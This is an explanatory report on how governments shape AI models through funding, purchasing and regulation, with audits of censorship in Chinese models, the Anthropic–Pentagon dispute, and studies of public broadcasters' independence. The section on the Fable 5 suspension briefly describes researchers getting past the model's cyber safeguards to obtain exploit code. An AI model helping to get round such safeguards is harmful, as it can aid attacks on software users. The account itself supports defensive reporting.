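A government can influence AI models in ways that advertisers and subscribers cannot, because it also makes the law. It can pay for a model's training, buy services from a developer that trained its model with other money, or give the developer a legal order. The consequences of refusing usually show which power the government is using. Refusal may end the project if the government is paying for the training, and loses the developer a sale if the government is buying services. A developer that refuses a legal order risks fines, prosecution or closure, whoever paid for the model.

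A safeguard against one government power may be useless against another. An independent board could distribute training grants so that ministers cannot use them to influence a model, but it could do nothing about a content law that applies to every developer in the country.

### China's content rules

China relies heavily on regulation. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values". They ban content that incites people to subvert state power, damages the country's image or undermines national unity, as well as pornography and the promotion of terrorism. Services that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities.

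Under a technical standard from February 2024, developers check samples of their training data and reject any source in which more than 5 percent of the material is illegal or harmful. They then test the model on a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5 percent of a set of permitted ones. A national standard with similar requirements took effect in November 2025.

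The permitted questions cover China's political system, history and national heroes, so a model that refused to discuss politics at all would fail. Developers therefore have to train their models to give answers that the authorities accept, and those answers are harder for users to recognise as censorship than a refusal.

Private money paid for many of these models. The hedge fund High-Flyer financed DeepSeek's early work, and Baidu, which makes Ernie Bot, is a listed company that built its business on search advertising. City government funds have invested in some other developers, such as Zhipu, but all of them must follow the same content rules. Competition therefore protects users less than it does in Besley and Prat's theory, because a government that licenses every developer does not have to pay each one to stay silent.

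### Audits of Chinese models

In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu (2026) asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, and repeated the experiment 100 times. DeepSeek refused 36 percent of the questions and Ernie Bot 32 percent, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama models refused less than 3 percent. The Chinese models' answers also tended to be shorter and less accurate.

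Pan and Xu asked the questions in both Chinese and English, and the language made less difference than the country where the developer was based. This suggests that developers added restrictions during tuning, though these differences may also come partly from the Chinese text that the models learned from, much of which censors had already filtered. The audit cannot fully separate the two causes, because outsiders cannot see most of the training data or the reward signal.

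Refusal rates depend heavily on the choice of questions. Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI models, gave DeepSeek-R1 1,360 prompts on subjects it expected to be sensitive in China, and the model refused about 85 percent. A person who mostly asks for help with code would rarely be refused. The audits show that the restrictions exist and roughly which subjects they cover, but they don't measure how often the restrictions affect ordinary users.

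In September 2025, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported from its own audit that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it used for comparison. The agency has an interest in making American models look better than their Chinese rivals, but its finding agrees with Pan and Xu's and covers false statements, which a count of refusals would miss.

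A government has less control over a model once it leaves the country. DeepSeek published R1's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone could download and retrain it. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version retrained on about 40,000 prompts covering subjects censored in China. Retraining at this scale costs far less than training a new model. But most people use a model without changing it, and a foreign company that adapts a Chinese model for customer service has little reason to check its answers about Tiananmen Square.

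### State media in the training data

A government can also influence models it neither pays for nor regulates. Developers gather training text from the open web, where state media publish enormous amounts of free text. If a government controls a large share of the news in a language, a model trained on text in that language will absorb some of the government's point of view.

In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Hannah Waight, Eddie Yang and colleagues examined this in six studies. They first compared answers across countries and languages, and found that models described governments more favourably in the languages of countries with less press freedom. This correlation could have other causes, such as differences in what people in those countries write about their governments, so the researchers looked at China in more detail.

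Researchers found text written or coordinated by the Chinese state in datasets that developers use for training. When they gave an open model additional pretraining on such text, its answers about China's leaders and institutions became more positive. Because this was an experiment, it shows that state media can cause the shift. They also questioned commercial models in Chinese and English, and the answers about China's leaders and institutions were more favourable in Chinese.

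The experiment does not show how much of the bias in a commercial model comes from state media, because a developer mixes that text with trillions of other words and then tunes the model. The comparison between languages covers real products but cannot isolate the cause. Together they make it likely that state media influence American models, including ones whose developers have never dealt with the Chinese government. To prevent this, a developer would have to select its data more carefully, which is difficult in languages where independent reporting is scarce. Neither a subscription nor a ban on advertising would prevent it.

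Researchers agree less about whether governments can exploit the effect on purpose. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims spread by Pravda, a network of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) then tested four chatbots and found that only 5 percent of answers repeated disinformation and 8 percent referred to Pravda sites. They attributed most of those references to a shortage of other sources on obscure topics. Both tests used chatbots that can search the web, so the results are weak evidence of what the models learned in training.

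### What the US government asks for as a customer

In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order that requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model should give accurate answers and indicate when they are uncertain. "Ideological neutrality" means developers should not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. The order criticizes a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in its pictures.

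The order uses the government's purchasing power. A developer may ignore it and still sell to everyone else, but if the developer signs a federal contract and breaks the terms, the agency can end the contract and charge it for removing the model. The White House budget office's December 2025 guidance relies mostly on documents that vendors supply: an acceptable-use policy, a description of the model and its limits, instructions for users, and a way to report biased answers. Agencies may ask for more detail about training and testing, but the guidance discourages them from demanding sensitive material such as the model's weights.

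Few people would object to accuracy or neutrality, but the customer deciding what counts as ideology is a government with political opponents. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma and gives no example from the political right. A developer that wants federal business might therefore correct a left-wing bias more eagerly than a right-wing one, even if no official ever complains.

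OpenAI and Anthropic both published measurements of their models' political balance within four months of the order. Both had studied the subject before, and the timing does not prove that the order changed how they trained their models.

A government's requirements as a customer affect the public only if the public gets the same model. The Pentagon, for example, has used a separate family of models called Claude Gov since March 2025. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version, which refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A separate version meets a government's requirements without changing the model everyone else uses, but a developer will make one only for a customer that is worth the expense.

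### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began as an ordinary contract disagreement. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms of use already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon had granted it a Top Secret facility clearance while those limits were in place.

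That autumn the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that surveillance laws did not account for what AI makes possible. The Pentagon held that a private company should not have a veto over military decisions. Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, also said Anthropic had proposed that the Pentagon call the company for permission when it needed an exception.

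Both sides had a reasonable point. An elected government answers to voters for how it fights, and Anthropic's executives do not, but a manufacturer may ordinarily decline to sell its product for a purpose it considers unsafe. The limits also depended on the Pentagon keeping its promise, because Anthropic could neither see how the Pentagon used Claude nor switch it off.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. He might instead treat the company as essential to national security and invoke the Defense Production Act, which he said could compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions.

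Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designation, which followed in early March, was narrower and legally excluded Anthropic from supplying national security systems. The day after the date on the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

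At this point the government had gone from buying Anthropic's models to giving the company orders. The lost contract was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.15 percent of Anthropic's revenue at the rate it reached in the third quarter of 2026. But Anthropic told the court that a ban on dealing with contractors could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, because many large companies do some work for the military. The government would have had much less influence if it could only have withheld its own purchases.

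The courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She blocked the agencies from carrying out Trump's directive and struck down the ban on contractors and the designation. By then, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Lin also stressed that the Pentagon could still choose another vendor.

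Hegseth had made a parallel designation under a different law, and Anthropic challenged it in a federal appeals court in Washington. In September, a three-judge panel upheld the designation by two votes to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority found it reasonable to worry that an overly restricted model might stop working during a military operation, and rejected the claim of retaliation. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government since 2018.

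Anthropic kept its two restrictions but lost Pentagon business and spent most of a year in court. It may have gained customers elsewhere. An April appeals court order, reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), cites a message in which Amodei told staff that the public saw them as heroes and that Claude had reached second place in the App Store. Income from other customers made it easier for Anthropic to keep the restrictions. A developer that got most of its revenue from the Pentagon would have found that very hard, whatever its principles.

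Competition did not protect Anthropic's restrictions. Hegseth told the company that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. More competitors make it easier for a government to find the one willing supplier it needs, whereas a government that wants to suppress news has to win over every outlet.

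### The order to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive work. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign person access to it, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic.

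Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not check users' nationality that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone, while its older models stayed available. The Miami Herald reported that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. The government was therefore giving an order, not acting as a payer or customer, and the order would have bound even a developer that had never received public money.

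The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. The information came from a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. They had prompted Fable to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic tested older and weaker models, including some from other companies, and found that many could do the same.

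The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and users got Fable back the next day. By then Anthropic had added a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Blocked requests go to an older model. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to work with its testers, and substantial computing power. These measures concern security, and there is no sign that the government asked for changes to Fable's political answers.

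Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick worked with Anthropic to "ensure alignment across the US Government", according to a statement quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). That more naturally means agreement between government departments than a demand about the model's values. Fortune's (2026) account of the statement, that Lutnick had worked to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, sounds more like such a demand.

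The process is still worrying. The Miami Herald cited a person close to Anthropic as saying that the government had tested Fable and approved its release beforehand. The official in charge of export controls told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and were not legally required to, according to S&P Global (2026). The legal basis is also uncertain. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions whether offering access to a model counts as an export. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

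China's content thresholds have a far more troubling purpose, but developers can at least read them before launching a model. When officials can use a power without notice or published standards, developers have a reason to please the government on other matters too. Officials may not need to issue a formal order. That same June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers after the government asked it to, as Axios also reported.

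### Apertus, a model paid for by Swiss taxpayers

Switzerland is a fairly clear example of a government paying for training. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released the language model Apertus in September 2025. Public money paid for the computer and most of the researchers. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens of text in more than 1,000 languages. The developers published the weights, the code and the methods for reconstructing the training data, which almost no commercial developer does.

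The researchers, not ministers, decided what values the model should follow. They wrote a Swiss AI Charter, a short model specification that draws on Swiss traditions such as neutrality, consensus and respect for linguistic minorities. They used it mainly for contested subjects. Another language model scored possible answers by how well they followed the charter, so the charter directly influenced the reward signal.

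The team also surveyed a small group of Swiss residents, most of whom supported the charter's principles. Some private developers have consulted the public too. But the residents were responding to a text the researchers had already written, and it is easy to agree with a principle such as respectful communication. They would probably disagree more if they had to choose between two answers about immigration or the country's relationship with the European Union. The survey shows that the charter did not offend many people, but it does not show that the charter represents them.

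Swiss law gives the two universities autonomy, and parliament approves their funding in four-year periods, so a minister who dislikes one of the model's answers cannot easily cut their funding the next month. The government does appoint both universities' presidents. There is no public evidence that it tried to influence the charter, but it had little reason to, because few people use Apertus. It would have more reason if millions of Swiss voters asked Apertus about a referendum, and governments have cut the budgets of broadcasters much more popular than Apertus.

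Apertus was never a frontier model. Its developers reported an average score of 67.5 percent on six tests of general language understanding, almost the same as Meta's Llama 3.1 of similar size (67.3) and a little below Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (69.8). Both models were about a year old when Apertus appeared, and Apertus was further behind the best open models in mathematics and programming. It is much further behind the leading models of late 2026, which can do a day's skilled programming work on their own. Someone who wants an assistant with Swiss public values currently has to accept a much less capable one, which most people will not do.

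### BLOOM and its volunteers

France supported the training of BLOOM, a model released in July 2022, with time worth an estimated €3 million on a public supercomputer near Paris. More than 1,000 researchers from dozens of countries built the model, most of them as volunteers, and the American company Hugging Face coordinated the work. The researchers organised themselves into working groups, wrote an ethical charter and chose 46 human languages to include.

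They also wrote a licence that prohibits some uses, including predicting, for law enforcement or immigration control, whether a person will commit a crime. French taxpayers had therefore helped pay for a model that its makers forbade the French police to use in that way. France does not appear to have objected, whereas the Pentagon tried to punish Anthropic over restrictions on a model whose training the Pentagon had not paid for. The amount of public money is evidently a poor guide to how much control a government will demand. The model's usefulness to the state and any conditions attached to the grant matter more.

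The volunteers were independent, but they had no mandate from French voters, and people with the time and skill to contribute were not a cross-section of the public. The project also had no secure income for a successor, so BLOOM soon fell behind newer models. Apertus has the support of permanent institutions and a national supercomputer, which makes another version easier to fund but leaves it more dependent on one government's budget.

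### The case for public money

The main advantage of public funding is that legislators, unlike advertisers and investors, answer to voters. They approve the money, can question those who spend it, and can lose their seats if enough voters object. But the public mandate for a model is weak, because support for a research budget does not imply support for a particular charter. Almost no Swiss voter chose a candidate because of Apertus. The mandate also comes from the majority, and a minority may need protection from that majority.

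Open methods are easier to defend. A public developer has no trade secrets to protect from competitors, so the public can reasonably ask it to publish its data, code and tests. Outsiders can then check how much state media a model learned from, or retrain it without the charter and compare the answers. Researchers cannot make a similar comparison for advertising on ChatGPT. Openness is not unique to public funding, though. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, publishes similar detail about its OLMo models. A government that trained a model for its own intelligence agencies would presumably publish nothing.

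The case is also strong for languages that companies neglect because the speakers bring in too little revenue. Romansh, Switzerland's fourth national language, has around 60,000 speakers, nearly all of whom also speak German. Even if each speaker brought in $5 a year, the total would be about $300,000, and most would use a German-speaking assistant anyway. A public developer can include Romansh because the country has decided that the language should survive.

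Commercial models also learn small languages because they are trained on most of the web, and a large model trained on little Romansh may still write it better than a small model trained on more. Public money might therefore do more good if it paid for texts, recordings and tests that every developer could use. Speakers of these languages would then benefit whichever assistant they chose, though they would have no say over its other values.

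## Statistical studies of public broadcasters' independence

Public money for AI models is too recent to show how well the law protects a publicly funded developer from politicians, but researchers have compared public broadcasters in dozens of democracies. They distinguish formal independence, the protection an institution has in law, from de facto independence, the freedom it has in practice. Researchers can assess formal independence by reading the law, but they have to infer de facto independence from indirect evidence because they can't observe every contact between ministers and editors.

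### Counting chief executives

Hanretty (2009), in *The Political Independence of Public Service Broadcasters*, inferred it from the careers of 266 chief executives, adapting a method that economists had used for central banks. A chief executive who has just arrived knows too little about the organisation to defend it, and one who leaves soon after a change of government may well have lost the job to politics. The score is

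I = 1 − (TOR + VUL) / 2

TOR, the turnover rate, is 1 divided by the average number of years a chief executive stays. VUL, for vulnerability, is the share of changes of government that are followed within six months by a change of chief executive. If chief executives stay five years on average, and two out of ten changes of government are followed by a new one within six months, TOR and VUL are both 0.2 and the broadcaster scores 0.8. If they stay two years and the share is six out of ten, it scores 0.45.

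Switzerland's broadcaster had the highest independence score, 0.96, and Bulgarian television had the lowest, 0.27. The BBC scored 0.89, Spain's broadcaster 0.56 and Hungary's 0.36. The 36 scores cover 34 organisations because Hanretty split Italy's Rai and France Télévision into two periods each. Rai's score fell from 0.81 in 1975–93 to 0.42 in 1993–2004.

The score misses some kinds of political control. After the Italian election of 2001, the new government waited nine months for the old board's term to run out, so the change fell outside the six-month window. A chief executive may also keep the job by obeying every government. Hanretty thought this was rare, since only 12 of the 266 chief executives stayed for more than 12 years, but an obedient one could just as easily leave after six years.

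Hanretty also compared the scores with opinion polls. In Britain, Denmark and Canada, where the broadcasters score between 0.86 and 0.89, 35 to 42 percent of people thought their broadcaster was independent of the government. The Italian poll fits the scores less well than Hanretty suggests. In 1988, during Rai's better period, only 4.1 percent of Italians considered it outside politics. France Télévision's score of 0.72 was lower than Rai's in that period, but 22 percent of French people thought their media were independent of political interests.

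Italy's parties have traditionally divided Rai's senior posts among themselves, which may explain the mismatch. If every large party has its share, none needs to remove the chief executive after an election. The score can therefore miss political control that several parties share, even though it can detect a government taking over a broadcaster.

### Legal protection and the market for news

Hanretty measured formal independence with an index from 0 to 1 that averages two scores. The first covers how long members of the supervisory board and the management serve, who appoints them, and whether anyone can dismiss them. For example, a term of more than six years earns 1 point, and no fixed term earns 0. The second covers seven ways in which politicians can reward or punish a broadcaster, such as questioning its managers or refusing it permission to borrow. One of the seven is funding. A licence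 fee that rises automatically earns 1 point, one that politicians raise at their discretion earns 0.75, advertising earns 0.5, a grant for several years earns 0.25, and an annual grant earns 0.

Hanretty also expected a large news market to help independence, and measured market size by newspaper circulation per 1,000 people in 1975. The regression also tested two rival explanations: the distance between a country's political parties and the civil service's freedom from political interference. The table gives each factor's estimated effect on the independence score, with the p-value in brackets. The p-value is the probability of finding an association at least this strong if none existed.

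| Factor | All factors included | Hanretty's reduced model |
|---|---|---|
| Legal protection | 0.322 (0.087) | 0.411 (0.020) |
| Newspaper circulation (logarithm) | 0.109 (0.051) | 0.125 (0.007) |
| Distance between parties | 0.001 (0.951) | left out |
| Civil service free from interference | 0.031 (0.142) | left out |
| Circulation in post-communist countries | −0.037 (below 0.001) | −0.038 (below 0.001) |
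| Share of variation explained (adjusted) | 58% | 54% |

In the reduced model, predicted independence is about 0.28 higher under the strongest law in the data, which scores 0.82, than under the weakest, which scores 0.15. That difference is nearly as large as the gap between the BBC and South Africa's broadcaster. Doubling newspaper circulation raises the prediction by about 0.09. The post-communist row corrects for circulation figures that communist governments had inflated, and lowers the prediction for those countries by roughly 0.2. This effect could equally reflect other things those countries have in common.

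Hanretty dropped the rival explanations because neither was statistically significant and 36 cases are too few for so many factors. But the larger model that includes them explains more of the variation, even after adjustment for the extra factors, and in that model the effect of legal protection is not significant at the usual 0.05 level. Some of the apparent benefit of a good law may come from an impartial civil service. That would matter to a country hoping to protect a public AI developer by copying the BBC's charter, because it could not also copy the British civil service.

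Hanretty used the reduced model to predict that a 2006 Spanish reform, which raised the country's legal protection from 0.5 to 0.8, would raise independence from 0.49 to 0.78. Only about 0.12 of that 0.29 rise comes from the better law. The rest comes from an assumption that Spain's public broadcaster, which had been less independent than the model predicted, would reach the predicted level.

Another of Hanretty's findings conflicts with the index. A broadcaster scores higher on the index if parliament appoints its board than if the government does, on the theory that parties who must agree will choose someone neutral. But in the six countries Hanretty studied in detail, governments appointed the least partisan boards. The thesis retells an anecdote in which British officials assured puzzled Italians that a minister who joins the Queen's government is no longer merely a party representative.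 Where ministers behave that way, a board can be nonpartisan even if the government appoints it.

The six histories of broadcasters in Italy, Spain, Britain, Ireland, Sweden and Denmark suggest why newspapers matter to broadcasters' independence. Where many people bought newspapers, press agencies and journalists' associations had already written rules for reporting the news. Broadcasters adopted the agencies' house styles and learned from the associations. Politicians had less to gain from replacing a journalist, since the replacement would write much the same story. Where the market for news was small, broadcasters had no such experience to draw on, and their journalism attracted political intervention.

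Hanretty argues that professional rules reduce the motive to interfere, while legal protection reduces the opportunity. The regression can't test the effect of professional rules directly because it uses newspaper circulation as a rough stand-in for them. Circulation also rises with literacy and income, which may help a broadcaster in other ways.

### Similar funding, different risk

The Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom (CMPF), a research centre in Florence, provides newer data in its *Media Pluralism Monitor*. Its national experts assess about 200 variables in each country. One of the monitor's 20 indicators covers the governance, funding and coverage of public media. Scores are percentages, and a higher score means more risk.

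The Netherlands and Hungary both fund their public broadcasters from general taxation and advertising, but for 2022 the Netherlands scored 3 on this indicator and Hungary 96, according to *PSM governance structures*, a compilation of data on European public broadcasters. In the latest edition, CMPF's *The Netherlands 2026* (2026) scores the political independence of the country's media as a whole at 19, while CMPF's *Hungary 2026* (2026) scores Hungary's at 80. The Hungarian score mainly describes 2025, before voters replaced the government in April 2026.

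The low Dutch score does not quite fit the idea that law protects independence. CMPF's experts found broad agreement that politicians have little or no influence on Dutch media, but noted that no law guarantees this.

The table groups the 2022 scores for public media by type of funding. Its first row covers charges that people pay whether or not they own a television. Slovakia is in the last row because it did not abolish its licence fee until 2023.

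| Funding | Scores for 2022 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Charge on all households or adults | Germany 3, Sweden 3, Finland 23 | 10 |
| Licence fee and advertising | Portugal 21, Ireland 40, Croatia 50, Austria 52, Italy 71, Czechia 75 | 52 |
| General taxation, with or without advertising | Lithuania 3, Netherlands 3, Estonia 13, Belgium 21, Latvia 33, Romania 81, Bulgaria 94, Hungary 96 | 43 |
| A fee or levy together with other state money | Greece 58, Spain 67, Poland 83, Slovakia 92, Slovenia 96 | 79 |

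Tax-funded broadcasters do about 9 points better on average than those with a licence fee, contrary to the usual advice. With so few countries, and such variety within each group, the difference would have to be about 35 points to be unlikely to arise by chance. The result also depends on how the countries are classified. *PSM governance structures* counts Germany's charge as a licence fee, and Sweden, Finland, Spain and Slovakia as state-funded. With those categories, the averages are 45 for licence fees and 44 for state funding.

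The universal charge looks much better, but only three rich northern countries are in that row. Sweden introduced its charge in 2019 and had also scored 3 in 2016 and 2017, when it still had a licence fee. The poor average for mixed funding may also partly reflect problems that existed before the funding changed, because governments often add state money when a licence fee is already failing.

A country's history seems to matter more than its type of funding. The EU's post-communist members had an average score of 65, and the others averaged about 39. Yet Lithuania and Estonia had much lower scores than Italy or Malta, so neither wealth nor a long democratic tradition fully explains the differences.

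CMPF (2025) found especially severe risks to public media in eight countries. Of these, Italy and Croatia had licence fees, Hungary and Romania relied on general taxation, and Poland and Greece had mixed funding. The other two were Malta and Slovakia.

### What the experts' scores measure

The indicator is a poor test of how funding affects independence because funding is one of the things it scores. France scored 8 for 2021 and 38 for 2022, the year it replaced its licence fee with a share of value added tax. CMPF's experts objected that the French government would now decide the amount of funding each year. The higher score reflects that objection and does not show that ministers interfered with any programme. Denmark also completed its move from a licence fee to taxation in 2022, but its score rose only from 25 to 29.

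Some changes in score are hard to explain by events in the country. Finland's score fell from 58 to 23 in one year, although the same earmarked tax had funded its broadcaster, Yle, since 2013. New questions or a different interpretation of the old ones may explain the drop. In its report on Hungary, CMPF (2025) cites constant changes to the questionnaire as a reason for reporting bands of risk instead of exact percentages.

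The experts also judge coverage partly by reputation. CMPF's *Finland 2026* (2026) describes Finnish coverage of political parties as balanced, but adds that there is too little scientific evidence on the subject. Audiences may disagree with the experts. Romania is one of the eight severe cases, yet its public broadcasters are among the country's five most trusted media brands, according to the Reuters Institute, which studies journalism at the University of Oxford. Trust does not prove independence, since viewers may not notice a bias they share. To settle the matter, a researcher would have to measure the programmes themselves, for example by comparing how they treat the same minister before and after a change of government.

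### Whether the funding method matters

CMPF considers a well-designed licence fee safer than an allocation from the state budget, because the income is more stable and politicians have less say over it. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on the fee's design as much as on the fee itself. In Italy, repeated proposals to cut the licence fee serve as a veiled threat against unwelcome coverage. Finland has an earmarked tax, but Yle still lost 350 jobs to what CMPF calls politically motivated cuts.

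General taxation can also be fairly predictable. Lithuanian law gives the public broadcaster a fixed share of the revenue from certain taxes, while Romania's parliament approves an amount for its broadcasters without any set criteria. Lithuania's risk score for 2022 was 3, and Romania's was 81. But the two countries also appoint boards differently. Civil society chooses a third of Lithuania's council, whose members serve for six years, while Romania's parliament elects the board for four. Comparing the two countries therefore cannot show whether funding or appointments caused the difference in scores.

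Larger comparisons also have trouble separating the effects of funding from those of governance. Hanretty (2007), in *Five ways to govern a public broadcaster*, sorted about fifty broadcasters into types by the structure of their boards and who appoints the members, and found that each type tends to have its own method of funding. A statistical model needs many exceptions to this pattern to tell the two effects apart, and there are few.

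Hanretty's regression does not isolate the effect of funding, because funding is one item in its index of legal protection. Replacing an annual grant with a licence fee that rises automatically adds 1/14 to the index, which raises predicted independence by about 0.03. That figure follows from the weights Hanretty chose for the index, so it is not an estimate of funding's own effect.

There is moderate statistical evidence that legal protection as a whole makes broadcasters more independent, though part of the apparent effect may come from an impartial civil service or from a political culture that produces good laws. There is almost no evidence that the method of funding has a separate effect once appointments and law are taken into account, though it could have one that these studies are too small to detect. The cases suggest that a funder should worry more about who can change the amount,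 how quickly, and whether they have to give a reason than about what the charge is called.

The case that appointment rules protect independence is stronger, but no single rule is reliable. CMPF favours boards drawn from many parts of society, appointed by a two-thirds majority in parliament, and with staggered terms. Italy requires two-thirds of a parliamentary committee to confirm Rai's president, which has led to deadlock, and the parties still divide the posts. A government with enough votes can also weaken the rules, as Spain did to its own reform in 2024. A simple majority can now choose the Spanish board in a second round of voting, and members' terms are no longer staggered.

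### Public knowledge and democracy

In *Auntie Knows Best?* (2013), Stuart Soroka and colleagues used surveys in six countries to compare people who watched public television news with similar people who watched commercial news. The public broadcasters' viewers generally knew more about current affairs. This benefit appeared to be larger where the broadcaster had more formal independence, a higher share of public money and a bigger audience.

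Six countries are too few to show which of those features matters. Matching similar people also removes only the differences a survey measured, and people who already care about politics may choose the public channel for that reason.

Andrea Prat and David Strömberg followed the same group of Swedes from 1988 to 1991, when commercial television news arrived. People who started watching it learned more about politics than people who did not. They may have been growing more interested in politics anyway, but the study is still a reason not to assume that only publicly funded news informs people. The benefit may depend on whether a service reaches people who would otherwise have watched no news.

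Timothy Neff and Victor Pickard compared 33 countries in *Funding Democracy* (2021) and found that those whose public media had generous, secure funding and strong protection for their independence tended to have healthier democracies. Annual public funding ranged from about $3 a person in the United States to more than $100 in Norway. This suggests that the amount of money deserves as much attention as the way a country collects it, especially for AI, where few people will choose a model built on a small budget.

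The direction of cause is uncertain, though. A rich, stable democracy can afford a good broadcaster, and its politicians are used to leaving it alone. A government that is weakening the courts will probably also try to take over the broadcaster, and the country's scores for democracy and public media will then fall together, even if neither decline caused the other.

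## Case histories of political pressure on public broadcasters

Statistical studies suggest that law and appointments affect a public broadcaster's independence, but they can't show how a government gets a newsroom to change its coverage, or what hinders such attempts. Five national histories give more detail on both. They come from countries with good records, so they are better evidence of how pressure works than of how often governments use it.

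### Italy: a new government and a new news director

Since 1975, Italian law has given parliament, rather than the government, oversight of the public broadcaster, Rai. In practice, the governing coalition dominates the oversight committee. De Angelis and Vecchiato explain in *Panem et circenses* that, by custom, the largest governing party gets the first channel, a junior partner gets the second and the opposition gets the third. A new government can therefore change who runs the most-watched news programme without breaking any law.

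Italy's 2001 election moved power from the centre-left to a coalition led by Silvio Berlusconi, who also owned Mediaset, the main private television company. In *Partisan Control, Media Bias, and Viewer Responses*, Durante and Knight (2012) measured how much speaking time programmes gave politicians and found that news on Rai, the public broadcaster, then moved to the right. In response, right-wing viewers became more likely to choose Rai's news, while left-wing viewers moved from its first channel to its third, which the left still controlled. This switching offset a significant part, but not all, of the shift in content.

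To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 60 of 100 viewers watch the first channel, where right-wing politicians get 45 percent of the speaking time, and 40 watch the third, where they get 35 percent. On average, viewers see a right-wing share of 41 percent. If the first channel raises its right-wing share to 60 percent and nobody switches, the average rises to 50 percent. If ten of its viewers switch to the third channel, the average rises only to 47.5 percent.

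De Angelis and Vecchiato studied the opposite change, when Berlusconi's last government fell in November 2011 during a debt crisis. They used transcripts of more than 20,000 hours of news from Rai and Mediaset. A program placed each bulletin on a scale from hard news about politics and the economy to soft news such as gossip and sport. They then compared how the two companies' news changed after Berlusconi's fall. While he was in office, Rai had carried about 107 seconds less hard news a day, or 6 percent of a half-hour bulletin. Rai had mostly left stories out rather than slanted them, and the omissions increased support for Berlusconi's party.

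The comparison assumes that Mediaset's news stayed the same when its owner left office. The true effect on Rai was larger than 107 seconds if Mediaset also began to report more politics, and smaller if it began to report less. The director of Rai's main news programme lost the job a month after Berlusconi left office. This fits the theory of political control, but the director was also facing trial over company expenses.

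A politician's public anger could also affect programming. In 2002 Berlusconi accused two journalists and a comedian of making "criminal use" of public television, and all three soon disappeared from Rai's schedule. A court later ordered Rai to reinstate one of them, Michele Santoro. The main limits on government control were the courts and the opposition's hold on the third channel, so the party bargain that politicised Rai also preserved some variety.

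The European Media Freedom Act has required EU countries to have independent public media since August 2025, but Italy has been slow to comply. In July 2026 President Sergio Mattarella called the delay hard to understand and urged an end to the paralysis of the committee that oversees Rai, the public broadcaster, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Mattarella*. *RAI, nuovi avvertimenti all'Italia* (Bonini, 2026) reports that the European Commission then warned it could take legal action.

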